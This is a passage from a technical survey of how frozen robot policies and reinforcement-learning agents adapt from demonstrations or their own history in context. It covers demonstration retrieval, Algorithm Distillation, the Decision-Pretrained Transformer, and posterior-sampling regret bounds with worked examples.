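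The final test used starting positions that had not been used in the scoring. Over 19 tasks and 760 episodes per method, the robot succeeded in 66.4% of episodes with the five most useful demonstrations, 55.7% with the five most similar, 55.5% with five random ones and 43.8% with the five least useful. The advantage over choosing by similarity was about the same on the 12 tasks from a separate suite, none of which appeared in priming (10.2 points), as on the other seven (11.8 points). In one task, putting a wine bottle on a rack, the most similar demonstration ranked 19th out of 20 for usefulness.

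Similarity identified the right task when the tasks looked different. Li and colleagues mixed demonstrations from two tasks, and when the tasks were visually distinct, the five most similar demonstrations always came from the right one. When the tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, about half did, as expected by chance. Within one task, the average correlation between a pool's similarity and its success was only 0.10.

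The scores of individual demonstrations are unreliable. When Li and colleagues computed them separately from two halves of the starting positions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.14. The ranking still seems informative for picking pools of five, because the gap between the best and worst pools was large on new starting positions.

The gain also shrank with larger pools, from 12.9 points with three demonstrations to 11.8 with five and 0.7 with ten. The best ten of 20 make up half the collection, so they include many mediocre demonstrations. On the seven tasks in this comparison, success with the most useful pool fell from 77.5% with five demonstrations to 74.3% with ten, while success with the least useful pool rose from 54.6% to 66.1%. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a frame close to the current one. Even so, the five most useful demonstrations beat the full collection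 of 20 by 7.0 points over 560 pairs of episodes.

The scoring took 600 attempts per task, or about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. Trying ten random pools ten times each and keeping the best gave about two-thirds of the gain with 100 attempts. Like prompt tuning, choosing a pool this way leaves the weights unchanged but requires practice on the task, so it loses part of the appeal of adapting from demonstrations alone. On a physical robot, even 100 attempts could take more work than recording the 20 demonstrations.

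Selecting demonstrations can help only where the policy sometimes succeeds. Li and colleagues included only tasks on which the full pool of 20 demonstrations led to success in 25% to 85% of trial runs. Of the 73 further LIBERO tasks they screened, 12 qualified, 57 fell below this range and four were above it.

Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a separate version of RICL, which they trained on 20 LIBERO tasks and tested on 25 others, excluding any that it failed in all ten trials. All 25 tasks shared one retrieval pool. The policy succeeded in 40.0% of episodes with retrieval by image, 40.4% with retrieval by its own internal features and 26.0% with random retrieval. Retrieval by similarity therefore did better than random retrieval here, where it also had to find the right task. Adding the arm's position to the image made the retrieved frames more relevant by a standard measure,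 but success was slightly lower, at 36.8%.

They also found that image retrieval returned frames of the right task 87.2% of the time when the query was a frame from an expert's recording, but only 51.8% of the time when the query came from the policy's own attempts. Frames from another task were not always harmful, though. In one successful attempt to put milk in a basket, the policy first drew mainly on demonstrations with soup and tomato sauce.

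It is harder to explain why wrong demonstrations caused almost total failure in one study and were fairly harmless in others. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the policy still succeeded in 26.0% of attempts when given random frames. Sridhar and colleagues filled the pool with random demonstrations from priming, and the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts on three simple tasks, as often as the original policy. Demonstrations from a mixture of tasks may conflict and partly cancel out, whereas those from a single wrong task consistently favour the wrong movement. None of the three studies tested this. *RA-VLA* attributes weak adaptation partly to a policy's tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour, but the policy that Li and colleagues tested had nearly the opposite problem.

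### Matching the stage of the task

A long demonstration of the right task may still contain movements that are wrong for the current moment. In *ICI-VLA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore cut about 11,200 recordings into roughly 140,000 short examples, each labelled with a subtask such as opening a drawer. A frozen policy reads three of these examples at a time, together with the current observation.

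To find suitable examples, they trained a retriever to recognise similar movements. It first narrows the choice to examples with a compatible description. During training, a method called dynamic time warping then compares the recorded paths of the arm:

DTW(a, e) = min_W Σ δ(p_a,u, p_e,v), summed over the pairs (u, v) in W.

Here p_a,u and p_e,v are points on the two paths, δ is the distance between them, and W matches the points in order while allowing one arm to move faster than the other. Two drawer openings at different speeds can therefore count as nearly the same movement. The correct path is unavailable at run time, so the trained retriever selects examples using the images, instructions and arm position. It ranked the best-matching example first in 70.8% of test queries, up from 27.8% before this training.

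The system needed a change in training as well as good retrieval. The policy writes its actions as strings of numbers, and a model trained on examples in the same format can learn to continue a number sequence without using information about the scene. To counter this, Yang and colleagues masked some of the numbers in the correct answer during training, so that the model often had to predict the next one from an incomplete sequence. Masking raised the success rate from 71.5% to 97.7% on LIBERO, and from 10.7% to 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, a harder benchmark with two arms. VLA-0, a policy that also outputs text but takes no demonstrations as input, has published scores of 94.5% and 34.6% on the two benchmarks. Adding demonstrations to the input therefore seems to have lowered the success rate when the model was trained without masking.

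The high LIBERO score is compatible with the low scores reported by Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. Those two studies focused on tasks absent from priming, whereas Yang and colleagues used the same tasks in training and testing, with separate recordings. Yang and colleagues' trials on a physical robot are a stronger test because the objects, layouts and instructions were new. Their system succeeded in 83.2% of 1,000 attempts at grasping, drawer placement and sorting, compared with 63.0% for VLA-0 and 66.4% for π0, both policies without demonstrations.

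### Adding the demonstrator's aim

In a cluttered scene, the first movements of a demonstration may fit several goals. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, made the goal more explicit by adding a visual trace to every step. The trace is a line through five of the gripper's future positions in the image, between that step and the end of the episode. For a demonstration these positions are known, and a vision model can mark them automatically. The policy, built on ICRT, learns to predict its own trace before each action.

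On 12 unseen tasks with a physical robot, the scores were as follows, with half a point for picking up an object without placing it correctly:

| Policy | Poking an object | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|
| ICRT | 48.33% | 22.5% |
| Traces for the robot's own actions only | 51.67% | 40.83% |
| Traces in the demonstrations as well | 71.67% | 60.0% |

Much of the improvement came from the extra information in the demonstrations. In simulation, ICRT averaged 16.27% and the full method 33.34%. The best result, 54.05%, came from a variant that read the traces in the demonstrations but did not draw its own traces at run time. More demonstrations did not clearly help. On one task, the full method scored between 55% and 65% with one demonstration, 70% with two and 65% with three, but each score came from only ten attempts. Nguyen and colleagues examined 20 failures on each of two tasks and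 found that the trace was wrong in 40% of the failures on one task and 45% on the other. In the rest, the robot had the right goal but missed the object, dropped it or misplaced it.

Bao and colleagues studied an agent in which GPT-6 Astra plans the task and calls a frozen robot policy as a tool for grasping. The agent could already use written notes from earlier episodes, but notes can't easily record how a hand approaches a pot. They added one video demonstration per task and arranged it in levels, from a few still frames of the whole task down to short clips of single grasps and releases. The agent studies the still frames before it acts and opens a clip when it needs more detail. In one episode, it failed to pick up a moka pot from above, watched the clip of that grasp, and then grasped the pot by its handle. None of this required training the planner or the robot policy, which other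 developers had already fine-tuned on LIBERO.

With the videos, success rose from 92.6% to 96.5% on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark on which earlier policies had ignored their instructions. It rose from 86.7% to 95.8% on 120 variants from LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as lighting and camera angle. On long tasks with rearranged objects, the agent succeeded in 72% of episodes with notes alone, 74% with still frames added, 66% with the entire video and 84% when it could open clips as needed. In failed episodes, nearly all of them on long tasks, the agent opened 21.2 clips on average, compared with 4.3 in successful ones. It usually kept returning to the same kind of step that the robot policy could not carry out, most often a grasp.

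## Learning a new task from the agent's own history

Without a demonstration, a frozen agent has to find out what earns reward by acting, and then use the record of its own attempts. The program running the agent starts with an empty context and adds observations, actions and rewards as the agent acts. It keeps this record when an episode ends, so the agent can see its earlier attempts when it tries the same task again. The agent improves only if pretraining has taught it to explore while it knows little and to return to whatever earned a reward. Recordings of experts are poor training data for exploration, because experts already know where to go.

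### Imitating a whole learning history

Laskin and colleagues copied both skills from existing reinforcement-learning algorithms. In the first stage of Algorithm Distillation, an algorithm learns many tasks separately, each from scratch, while a program saves everything from the first clumsy episode to the last competent one. They collected 2,000 of these learning histories for tasks in dark grids and 4,000 for Watermaze, a three-dimensional game in which the agent looks for a hidden platform. In the second stage, a transformer learns to predict each recorded action from what came before it, by reducing

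L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t^(n) | h_{t−1}^(n), o_t^(n)).

Here n is the task index, o_t is the current observation, and h_{t−1} is the history of observations, actions and rewards up to the previous step.

This is the usual loss for imitation, but the imitated behaviour improves over the course of the history. A network given several past episodes therefore predicts best if its actions are slightly better than those in its context. The context has to be long enough to show the improvement. In one of the dark grids, learning first appeared when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four. A control network trained with the same loss, but only on expert recordings, failed to explore in most settings.

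On a new task, the frozen transformer gets almost no reward at first. Once it finds a reward by chance, that episode stays in the context, and the transformer predicts what a learner would do after finding a reward. The improved episode then enters the context too. Laskin and colleagues tested this in a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible key and an invisible door, each worth one point if the agent finds them in that order. The grid allows 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, of which fewer than 2,000 occurred in training. The transformer became nearly optimal on mostly unseen combinations. In Watermaze, it came within 13% of an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps.

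The transformer also learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithm it had imitated, although the algorithm reached slightly higher final scores. One way to get this faster learning is to keep only every tenth episode of each training history, so that the network learns to improve in larger jumps. In another test, Laskin and colleagues filled the context with recordings from partway through a learning history. The control network stayed roughly at the recorded level of skill, while the transformer improved until it was near-optimal.

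The method needs a complete learning history for every training task, so each task must first be solved the slow way. It also suits short episodes, because when one episode takes thousands of steps, processing a context that covers several episodes takes a great deal of compute. Laskin and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation.

### Predicting the best action

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer of Lee and colleagues does not need histories that show improvement. Each training example consists of a task, a dataset D of steps recorded in that task, a state s drawn separately, and the best action a* in that state. The steps in D can come from an expert, a learning algorithm or random wandering. The network learns to predict a* from growing portions of D:

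L(θ) = −E[Σ_j log M_θ(a* | s, D_j)],

where D_j is the first j steps of the dataset and M_θ gives the network's probability for each action.

The agent explores because the network is uncertain about the task, even though the loss doesn't reward exploration. If D fits several tasks, the network minimises its loss by giving each action the probability that it is the best one. For example, if the records of a five-armed bandit leave a 60% chance that arm 2 is best and a 10% chance for each of the others, an agent that samples from these probabilities pulls arm 2 in six pulls out of ten and tests the other arms in the rest. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities concentrate and the agent tests less. Over 500 pulls on new bandits, the frozen transformer matched UCB and Thompson sampling, two classical algorithms designed for exploration. When it had only a fixed dataset and could not explore,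 Lee and colleagues had it take the most probable action instead of sampling. The next section covers the theorem behind the agent's resemblance to Thompson sampling.

In the dark grid, the agent trained on 80 goals and was tested on the other 20. *ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) reports its return as under 2 in the first episode and 75 after 39 episodes. The agent probably starts slowly in part because the program adds an episode to the context only when the episode is over. During the first episode, the agent can't tell which cells it has already searched. In later episodes it can avoid those cells, and once it has stepped on the goal it can walk straight back. Despite the slow start, the agent solved tasks faster on average than Algorithm Distillation.

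The frozen agent can also outperform the algorithm that produced its data. Lee and colleagues built bandits whose payouts depended on a few features shared across arms, and collected the datasets with a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The transformer learned the structure and performed nearly as well as an algorithm that was given the features in advance.

The obvious drawback is that somebody must know the best action in every training task to provide the label a*. Lee and colleagues replaced these labels with the actions of agents trained by PPO, and the results were about as good. The mix of datasets in pretraining also affects how the agent chooses actions. A second transformer, trained on datasets with many expert actions, was more likely to favor arms that had been chosen often, which helped when the new dataset also came from experts.

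### Training for reward over several attempts

Reinforcement pretraining needs no recordings at all, only a supply of tasks that return rewards. Duan and colleagues trained RL² to maximise

J(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_t], summed over all the episodes of one task.

A detour that reveals the goal in the first episode therefore gets credit for a short path in the second.

Duan and colleagues tested this in mazes seen from a first-person view. The network trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and then faced new small and large mazes for up to five episodes. These were the average lengths of its successful paths in 2016, from the best training run:

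| Episode in the same maze | Small maze, steps | Large maze, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

All of the improvement came in the second episode, and the network had never trained beyond that episode. In some small mazes the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. Part of the difficulty came from the training algorithm rather than the network. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate a near-optimal bandit strategy, it matched that strategy, although training it by reward on the hardest bandits had not reached that level.

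Later projects enlarged the memory and the range of tasks. The Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many have hidden rules, for instance that two objects turn into a third when they touch. AdA attempts each task several times, and its transformer memory carries over between attempts. For each step, the network predicts rewards r̂, values v̂ and action probabilities π̂ up to four steps ahead, and training reduces three errors:

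L_r = Σ(r̂ − r)², L_v = Σ(v̂ − G)², L_π = Σ KL(π′ ‖ π̂).

G is an estimate of the return, KL measures the difference between two distributions, and π′ is the current policy shifted towards actions that turned out better than expected. A program keeps selecting tasks that AdA can partly solve, because most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from.

On hand-designed tasks, AdA first tried different combinations of objects. Once it found one that worked, it repeated that combination with less wasted movement. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose with practice at least as steeply as that of human players, although the players reported a delay in their controls. AdA failed where the solution required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that hardly ever occurred in training.

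*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) introduces an agent of the same name that extends such training to more distant rewards. With the common discount γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004 of its value, so an agent gets almost no credit for finding something useful for a much later episode. With γ = 0.999, the same reward counts for 0.37 of its value. AMAGO trains stably at this higher discount by learning with many discounts at once. It also reuses stored experience from earlier in training, which RL² discards. On a version of the key-and-door task, AMAGO adapted several thousand steps sooner than Grigsby and colleagues' replication of Algorithm Distillation, whose pace depends on the histories it imitates. On a sample of robot-arm tasks, however, longer contexts made no difference to the best training scores and slightly lowered success on held-out tasks,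 a sign of overfitting.

ReLIC, the agent of Elawady and colleagues, uses a head camera to search unfamiliar simulated houses for small objects. It learns by PPO, which normally collects a full stretch of experience before each update. With a context of thousands of steps, that would make updates rare and training very slow. ReLIC therefore updates every 256 steps while the context is still filling, and computes the loss for these updates on only the newest steps. The network also has extra learned keys and values in every attention layer. Attention weights must add up to one, so a plain transformer has to spread weight over thousands of near-identical images even when none is useful. The extra keys and values can absorb that weight.

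ReLIC found the requested object in 23% of first episodes in a new house and 43% after 15 episodes. An RL² agent started at about 10% and got worse. Although Elawady and colleagues trained ReLIC with 4,000 steps of context, a version trained for longer kept improving over 32,000 steps and exceeded 55% after 80 episodes. In the dark grid of Lee and colleagues, another ReLIC agent earned 32 in its first episode and 89 after ten. Starting in a corner, an agent would average about 51 if it swept the grid row by row and about 92 if it knew the goal. The ReLIC agent's first-episode search was far better than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's but well short of the best plan.

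ReLIC became able to use experience late in its training. Checkpoints from the first 157 million steps performed the same in every episode. Between 262 and 367 million steps, success in the first episode rose by only 2 points, while success after 15 episodes rose by 10. The training tasks also had to be hard to memorise, because a network that can memorise where objects are in its training houses doesn't need to use its context. Elawady and colleagues therefore placed the objects at random.

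### Adding a value estimate to the context

Improvement over many episodes can still be erratic. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed sharp drops in return when they ran Algorithm Distillation on new tasks. They suspect that the network judges its actions by whole-episode returns, which include a lot of luck. If an agent makes a good move early and an unlucky one later, it receives only a low total return.

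Standard reinforcement learning deals with this by estimating how much reward to expect from each situation. Zhang and colleagues gave the frozen agent such an estimate. Their transformer outputs an action and a number v_t, the return it expects given the current state and everything in its context, and the program writes v_t into the context with the step. The network can then judge an action by

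r_t + γv_{t+1}

in place of the sum of all later rewards. With an exact value estimate, this target never varies more than the sum, because it averages over the luck still to come. Whether the frozen network really performs such a calculation is unproven, and Zhang and colleagues call their account a working interpretation.

Pretraining adds a term to the loss of Algorithm Distillation:

L = −log π_θ(a_t | s_t, C̄_t) + λ(v_t − Ĵ_k)²,

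where C̄_t is the context with the value estimates included, λ sets the weight of the second term, and Ĵ_k is the average return of the source algorithm's policy at learning stage k. The target is the same for every state at that stage, so the number tells the network how skilled the recorded policy was and little about which state is promising. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a clearer label for the stage of learning.

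On unseen 9 × 9 grids with walls to cross, the average return was 0.945, compared with 0.929 for Algorithm Distillation, and a measure of instability fell from 3.4% to 1.6%. On larger grids with more walls, the average return was 0.902, compared with 0.865 for Algorithm Distillation, and instability fell from 15.8% to 13.2%. These gains are small relative to the variation between tasks.

Another successor keeps the pretraining data and changes the objective. Wang and colleagues, who distinguish supervised from reinforcement pretraining, cite a 2025 study by Tarasov and colleagues that trained Algorithm Distillation's transformer for reward as well as imitation, and reported an improvement of about 30%. This fits the earlier methods, in which imitation makes training easier and a reward objective means the agent isn't limited to the pace at which its teacher learned.

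### Recognising a task and learning one

An agent can improve over repeated attempts because it has recognised a familiar kind of task, or because it has a procedure that also works on unfamiliar ones. The formula for b(ξ) in the first section describes recognition. It multiplies each task's prior probability by the evidence, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

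Success on held-out goals in a dark grid shows that the network did not simply memorise routes to the training goals, but it does not show that the network could learn a task with a different rule. When 80 of 100 cells are training goals, a held-out cell in the interior has on average about three training goals among its four neighbours. All 100 tasks also follow the same rule, that one fixed cell gives the reward. A network that represents the goal by its coordinates therefore only has to interpolate between those it has seen. Tests on unseen pairs of key and door positions have the same weakness.

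A stricter test changes a pattern that held in pretraining. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on ten-armed bandits in which the reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, then tested them on bandits in which it was under even-numbered arms 95% of the time. Algorithm Distillation still learned nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated, whereas RL² did not adapt to the reversal. Wang and colleagues argue that memorised training tasks can't explain such results, and that the network must be carrying out some form of reinforcement learning as it processes the context.

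The experiment rules out simple memorisation, but the agent could still be recognising a kind of task it saw in pretraining. Rewards were under even arms in 5% of pretraining, so an agent that relied on recognition would start with odds of 19 to 1 against that pattern, and moderately strong evidence can overturn such odds. The test tasks were also ten-armed bandits, as in pretraining. The two agents probably differ because one learned to imitate UCB, which treats all arms alike, while RL² learned to maximise reward, and favouring odd arms earned more reward in training.

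AdA's failure on the tool task is informative for the same reason. AdA usually improved with practice on its thousand test tasks, which came from the same distribution as its training tasks. When a solution needed a kind of action that training had almost never required, the agent did not find that action through extra attempts. In practice, we therefore need to know how much of a new task's structure a frozen agent's pretraining covered, and a list of unseen goals is little help in judging that.

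### Language models given their own scores

General language models are not pretrained specifically to learn by trial and error, but they can read a record of attempts and rewards as text. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems with many prompt designs. The only combination that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with a prompt that told it to reason step by step and summarized how often it had tried each arm and what rewards each had given. Even GPT-4 was unreliable when given the raw history. A common failure was to try the best arm a few times early on and never return to it.

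If the best arm pays 60% of the time, its first pull fails 40% of the time. An agent that gives up on an arm after one failure will therefore abandon the best arm in four runs out of ten. More pulls won't help, because the agent never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The summary probably helped because the model no longer had to count the results itself. It added no information, so the weakness was at least partly in processing the history.

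Song and colleagues (2025) reported better results in *Reward Is Enough*. The model received a numerical reward after each attempt at a task, and the next prompt contained all its earlier attempts with their rewards. Its answers improved as this record grew. The tasks were creative writing, simulated science experiments, and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The method also outperformed prompting methods based on written self-criticism, which a later section describes. In some experiments the model assigned the rewards itself and still improved.

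These findings are compatible. A bandit's arms have no meaning, so the model can learn about them only by trying each one often enough. A failed answer in the Game of 24 contains arithmetic that the model can read, check and alter, and the model can use its knowledge of mathematics to decide what to try next. Song and colleagues' results therefore show that rewards in the context can guide improvement, but not that the same model would explore a bandit well. The 2024 results concern models several generations old, so they don't establish a limit on current ones.

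### When the task changes midway

The agents above trained on tasks that stayed fixed while their context grew. If the task changes, part of the record no longer describes it. Suppose the dark-grid agent has collected rewards at column 7, row 4 for five episodes, and the goal then moves. On its next visit to that cell, the agent receives no reward. If the goal is assumed to be fixed, the earlier rewards rule out every other cell and the new zero rules out this one. No task from pretraining fits this record, so the formula for b(ξ) gives every cell a probability of zero.

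An agent that allowed for a change would instead conclude from the zero that the goal has moved and could be in any of the other 99 cells. These include the cells it found empty in the first episode, because that evidence was about the old goal. The agent has to discard correct observations along with the outdated rewards, and training only on fixed tasks would not teach a network to do this.

Changes are harder to notice when rewards are noisy. For example, suppose an arm that rewarded the agent in 80 of 100 pulls now does so only 20% of the time, while another arm does so 50% of the time. An agent that compares overall averages needs another 100 pulls of the first arm before its average falls to 50%. If the agent counts only the last 20 pulls, it needs ten. A short context window automatically causes this kind of forgetting, since old steps drop out as new ones arrive. But if the first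 arm later recovers, the agent with the short window no longer has the record of its earlier rewards.

Run and Ding classify such problems by what changes, how the change unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe. Past rewards mean something different after the reward rule changes, as do past actions after a button's effect changes. Changes may be abrupt or gradual, and an old situation may return. If a change is announced, the agent doesn't have to detect it. How the agent's record should be treated depends on the case, and the options range from discarding it to storing it separately until it applies again.

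Some training choices that help when the environment stays fixed could do harm when it changes. Elawady and colleagues shuffled the older episodes in ReLIC's context during training, because the order of past visits doesn't matter in a house where nothing moves, and the agent did worse in their tests without shuffling. If someone rearranges the house, however, the agent needs that order to tell which sighting of an object is the latest.

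Run and Ding also criticise the usual evaluations, which report success on held-out tasks or average improvement as the context grows. An agent that scores 90 in each of 90 episodes, then zero in the ten episodes after the goal moves, still averages 81. They recommend measuring how quickly performance recovers after a change and how much worse the agent does when outdated evidence remains in its context.

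## What can be proved about in-context adaptation

On new bandits, the frozen Decision-Pretrained Transformer did about as well as Thompson sampling, although nobody had programmed it to explore. Thompson sampling draws a possible task at random, in proportion to its probability given the evidence, and takes the best action for that task. Posterior sampling extends this to tasks with many steps by drawing a task at the start of each episode and following that task's best policy to the end. Lee and colleagues proved that an ideally trained transformer performs posterior sampling exactly.

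### The posterior-sampling theorem

Suppose that pretraining succeeds completely, so that for every context D the network's output equals the true distribution of the best action a* given D. For a bandit, the output is then

M_θ(a | D) = Σ b(ξ), summed over the tasks ξ in which a is the best action,

where b(ξ) is again the probability of task ξ given the context. An agent that samples its actions from M_θ therefore chooses each arm exactly as often as Thompson sampling would. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes this as three implicit steps: the network forms the distribution over tasks, draws a task and follows that task's optimal policy. In fact the network only has to output the resulting action probabilities, and it need not represent any particular task along the way.

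The equivalence holds only if the players who produced the pretraining contexts knew no more about the task than their own records show. If experts produced them, the network learns that a frequently pulled arm is probably good, and it will later treat its own frequent pulls as evidence that an arm is good. In tasks with many steps, there is also a risk that an agent that samples each action separately may take one step towards one possible goal and the next towards another. Lee and colleagues' theorem avoids this by assuming that the network also receives the actions already chosen in the current episode.

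The theorem is useful because earlier work had already bounded the regret of posterior sampling, which is the total reward lost compared with acting optimally throughout. For K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the expected regret is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · S · √(AK),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. This is an average over tasks drawn from the pretraining distribution. If the test tasks follow another distribution, in which no task is more than C times as probable as it was in pretraining, the bound grows by a factor of C. It concerns reward only, and the next section covers theorems about cost.

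The bound is far too loose to explain how fast these agents learn. For the dark grid with 100 cells, 5 actions and 100 steps per episode, it is about 224,000 · √K. No agent can lose more than 90 in an episode, so the bound becomes informative only after about six million episodes. The trained transformer earned 75 after 39 episodes. The bound is so loose because it allows for any rules of movement and reward, while in the grid only the goal is unknown.

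### Tasks inside and outside the prior

A bandit with two arms shows both what the theorem guarantees and where the guarantee ends. Suppose that pretraining contains two equally likely tasks. In one, arm A pays 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2, and in the other the rates are reversed. A new agent pulls A three times and observes a failure, a failure and a success. This sequence has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if A is the better arm, and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if B is. Hence

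P(B is better | context) = 0.128 / (0.032 + 0.128) = 0.128 / 0.160 = 0.8,

and the ideal network pulls B next with probability 0.8.

Every result changes the odds by a factor of four, towards A after a success of A or a failure of B, and towards B otherwise. Let x be the number of results that favour A minus the number that favour B. The agent then pulls A with probability 4^x / (1 + 4^x), which is 0.2 for x = −1, as above. If A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, each pull of either arm raises x with probability 0.8, and the agent soon settles on A. On average it pulls B only about 1.8 times, however long it plays, and so earns about 1.1 less reward than if it had always pulled A.

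Now suppose that the true rates are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. A is still better, but neither pretraining task fits. When the agent pulls A, it fails 70% of the time, so x falls by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per pull on average. When it pulls B, it fails 90% of the time, so x rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Whichever arm the agent favours, the results push it back towards the other. If q is the long-run share of pulls that go to A, the two movements must cancel:

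0.4 · q = 0.8 · (1 − q), so q = 2/3.

The agent pulls the worse arm a third of the time and loses (1/3) × (0.3 − 0.1), or about 0.067 per step, indefinitely. A longer context does not help. Neither does always choosing the more probable arm instead of sampling, because the balance does not depend on how the agent turns its beliefs into choices. A simple algorithm that kept exploring and compared the two arms' average payouts would eventually identify A as the better arm.

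This is consistent with the regret bound, which doesn't apply here because the true task had probability zero in pretraining and so no finite C exists. Lee and colleagues did observe that trained transformers coped with some reward distributions absent from pretraining. The theorem does not explain this robustness, which depends on how trained networks generalise.

### When training data are finite

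Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replaced perfect training with a finite number of recordings. In their framework, one algorithm plays and produces the contexts, and an expert labels each step with an action. The expert may know things that the network can't see, such as the true task. They proved that the network then learns the expert's average behaviour given what is visible:

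π(a | D_{t−1}, s_t) = E[probability that the expert chooses a | D_{t−1}, s_t].

This formula covers both kinds of supervised pretraining from the previous section. In Algorithm Distillation, the expert is the learning algorithm that produced the record, so the network reproduces that algorithm. In the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the expert knows the best action, and averaging over the tasks that remain possible gives posterior sampling.

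The result assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the network's weights comes close to this average. The reward lost through imperfect training over T steps is then at most of the order of

T² · √(R · log N / n),

plus a term for how far the best available weights fall short. Here n is the number of recordings, N measures how many distinguishable functions the network can represent, and R measures how differently the expert and the playing algorithm choose actions. The requirements are severe. Even if R and log N both equal 1, a task with 200 steps needs 1.6 billion recordings before the expression falls to 1.

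R equals 1 in Algorithm Distillation, because the same algorithm chooses the actions and provides the labels. R can be enormous when the recorded play is random. A player choosing at random among five arms reproduces a particular sequence of 20 pulls about once in 95 trillion attempts, so the recordings hardly ever show the histories that a good player would create. Training often works even when the bound's condition for guaranteed success isn't met. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, for example, learned from random contexts in practice.

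*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) considers a different weakness. Training a network to imitate a random player's recorded actions does not train it to choose better ones. The paper's network instead estimates the value of each action given the history. Its training target is the reward received plus the highest value it predicts for the next step. In the dark grid, this network earned an average of 14.46 after training on random recordings, while a version without the history as input earned 0.38.

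Their guarantee holds even if the recordings contain bad actions, provided they also include every history and action that an optimal policy would produce. The bound worsens with the square root of L, where 1/L is the probability of the rarest combination of history and action that occurs. Since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, L has much the same problem as R. The bound also contains the factor C from above, so it still doesn't cover tasks that never occurred in pretraining.

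### Testing whether trained networks sample from the posterior

A network trained on finite data might approximate posterior sampling, or it might make similar choices in some other way. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested this in October 2026. They call a network a posterior sampler if some prior over tasks and some fixed rule κ satisfy

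π(a | D) = Σ κ(a | ξ) b(ξ), summed over all tasks ξ,

for every context. The rule κ gives the probability of each action in a known task. The prior need not be the one used in pretraining, so a network could pass with unusual beliefs as long as it updated them correctly.

They derived two conditions that every such network must meet. One is that contexts with the same relevant evidence lead to the same action probabilities. In an ordinary bandit, the relevant evidence is how often the agent has pulled each arm and the total reward from each. After A has failed twice and succeeded once, the belief in B is 0.8, whatever order those results came in.

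The other condition is that an agent must not expect its beliefs to drift in a known direction. In the example, the agent believes that B is better with probability 0.8, so it expects another pull of A to succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A success would lower its belief in B to 0.5, and a failure would raise it to 16/17. The average is

0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 16/17 = 0.8,

exactly where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If the average were 0.9, the agent should already believe in B with probability 0.9.

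Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on bandits with five or ten arms. To test the first condition, they took 5,000 contexts and either sorted each one by reward or replaced each arm's rewards with different ones that had the same total. Neither change affects the relevant evidence, but both systematically changed the network's action probabilities. All the tests on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer rejected the condition, and the largest p-value was 0.0002.

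The martingale test requires a network that can simulate its own future, including rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants that predict rewards as well as actions, let them continue a context thousands of times, and compared the average action probabilities afterwards with those at the start. One variant failed every test, and the other, which had learned from records of Thompson sampling, failed all but two. Yet on bandits with normally distributed rewards, the second variant's losses closely followed those of Thompson sampling.

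Sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures. A modified network that could not detect the order of its context passed the sorting test by design, but it still failed when the rewards were replaced. A variant of this network that predicted rewards failed the martingale tests.

With 5,000 contexts, a test can detect deviations too small to affect performance, so the tiny p-values don't measure how far the networks were from posterior sampling. The networks were also small, with four layers and 32 numbers per token. Even so, the experiment undermines the common inference that a trained agent with Thompson-like performance has the beliefs, or the guarantees, of a posterior sampler. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other language models violated the martingale property on synthetic prediction tasks.

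Passing the sorting test would not always be desirable, because an agent whose task may change has to treat recent results differently from old ones.

### Learning algorithms inside a forward pass

Another group of theorems concerns whether a forward pass can carry out a learning algorithm, which is not obvious because the weights are fixed and the pass is only a series of matrix operations. Most of these theorems cover policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward a given policy will collect from each state. Policy evaluation does not include choosing a better policy.

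The standard algorithm is temporal-difference learning. Describe each state by d numbers, x, and estimate its value as xᵀw. For a recorded trajectory of n steps, one update is

w_{k+1} = w_k + (α/n) Σ_j e_j x_j, with e_j = R_{j+1} + γ x_{j+1}ᵀw_k − x_jᵀw_k.

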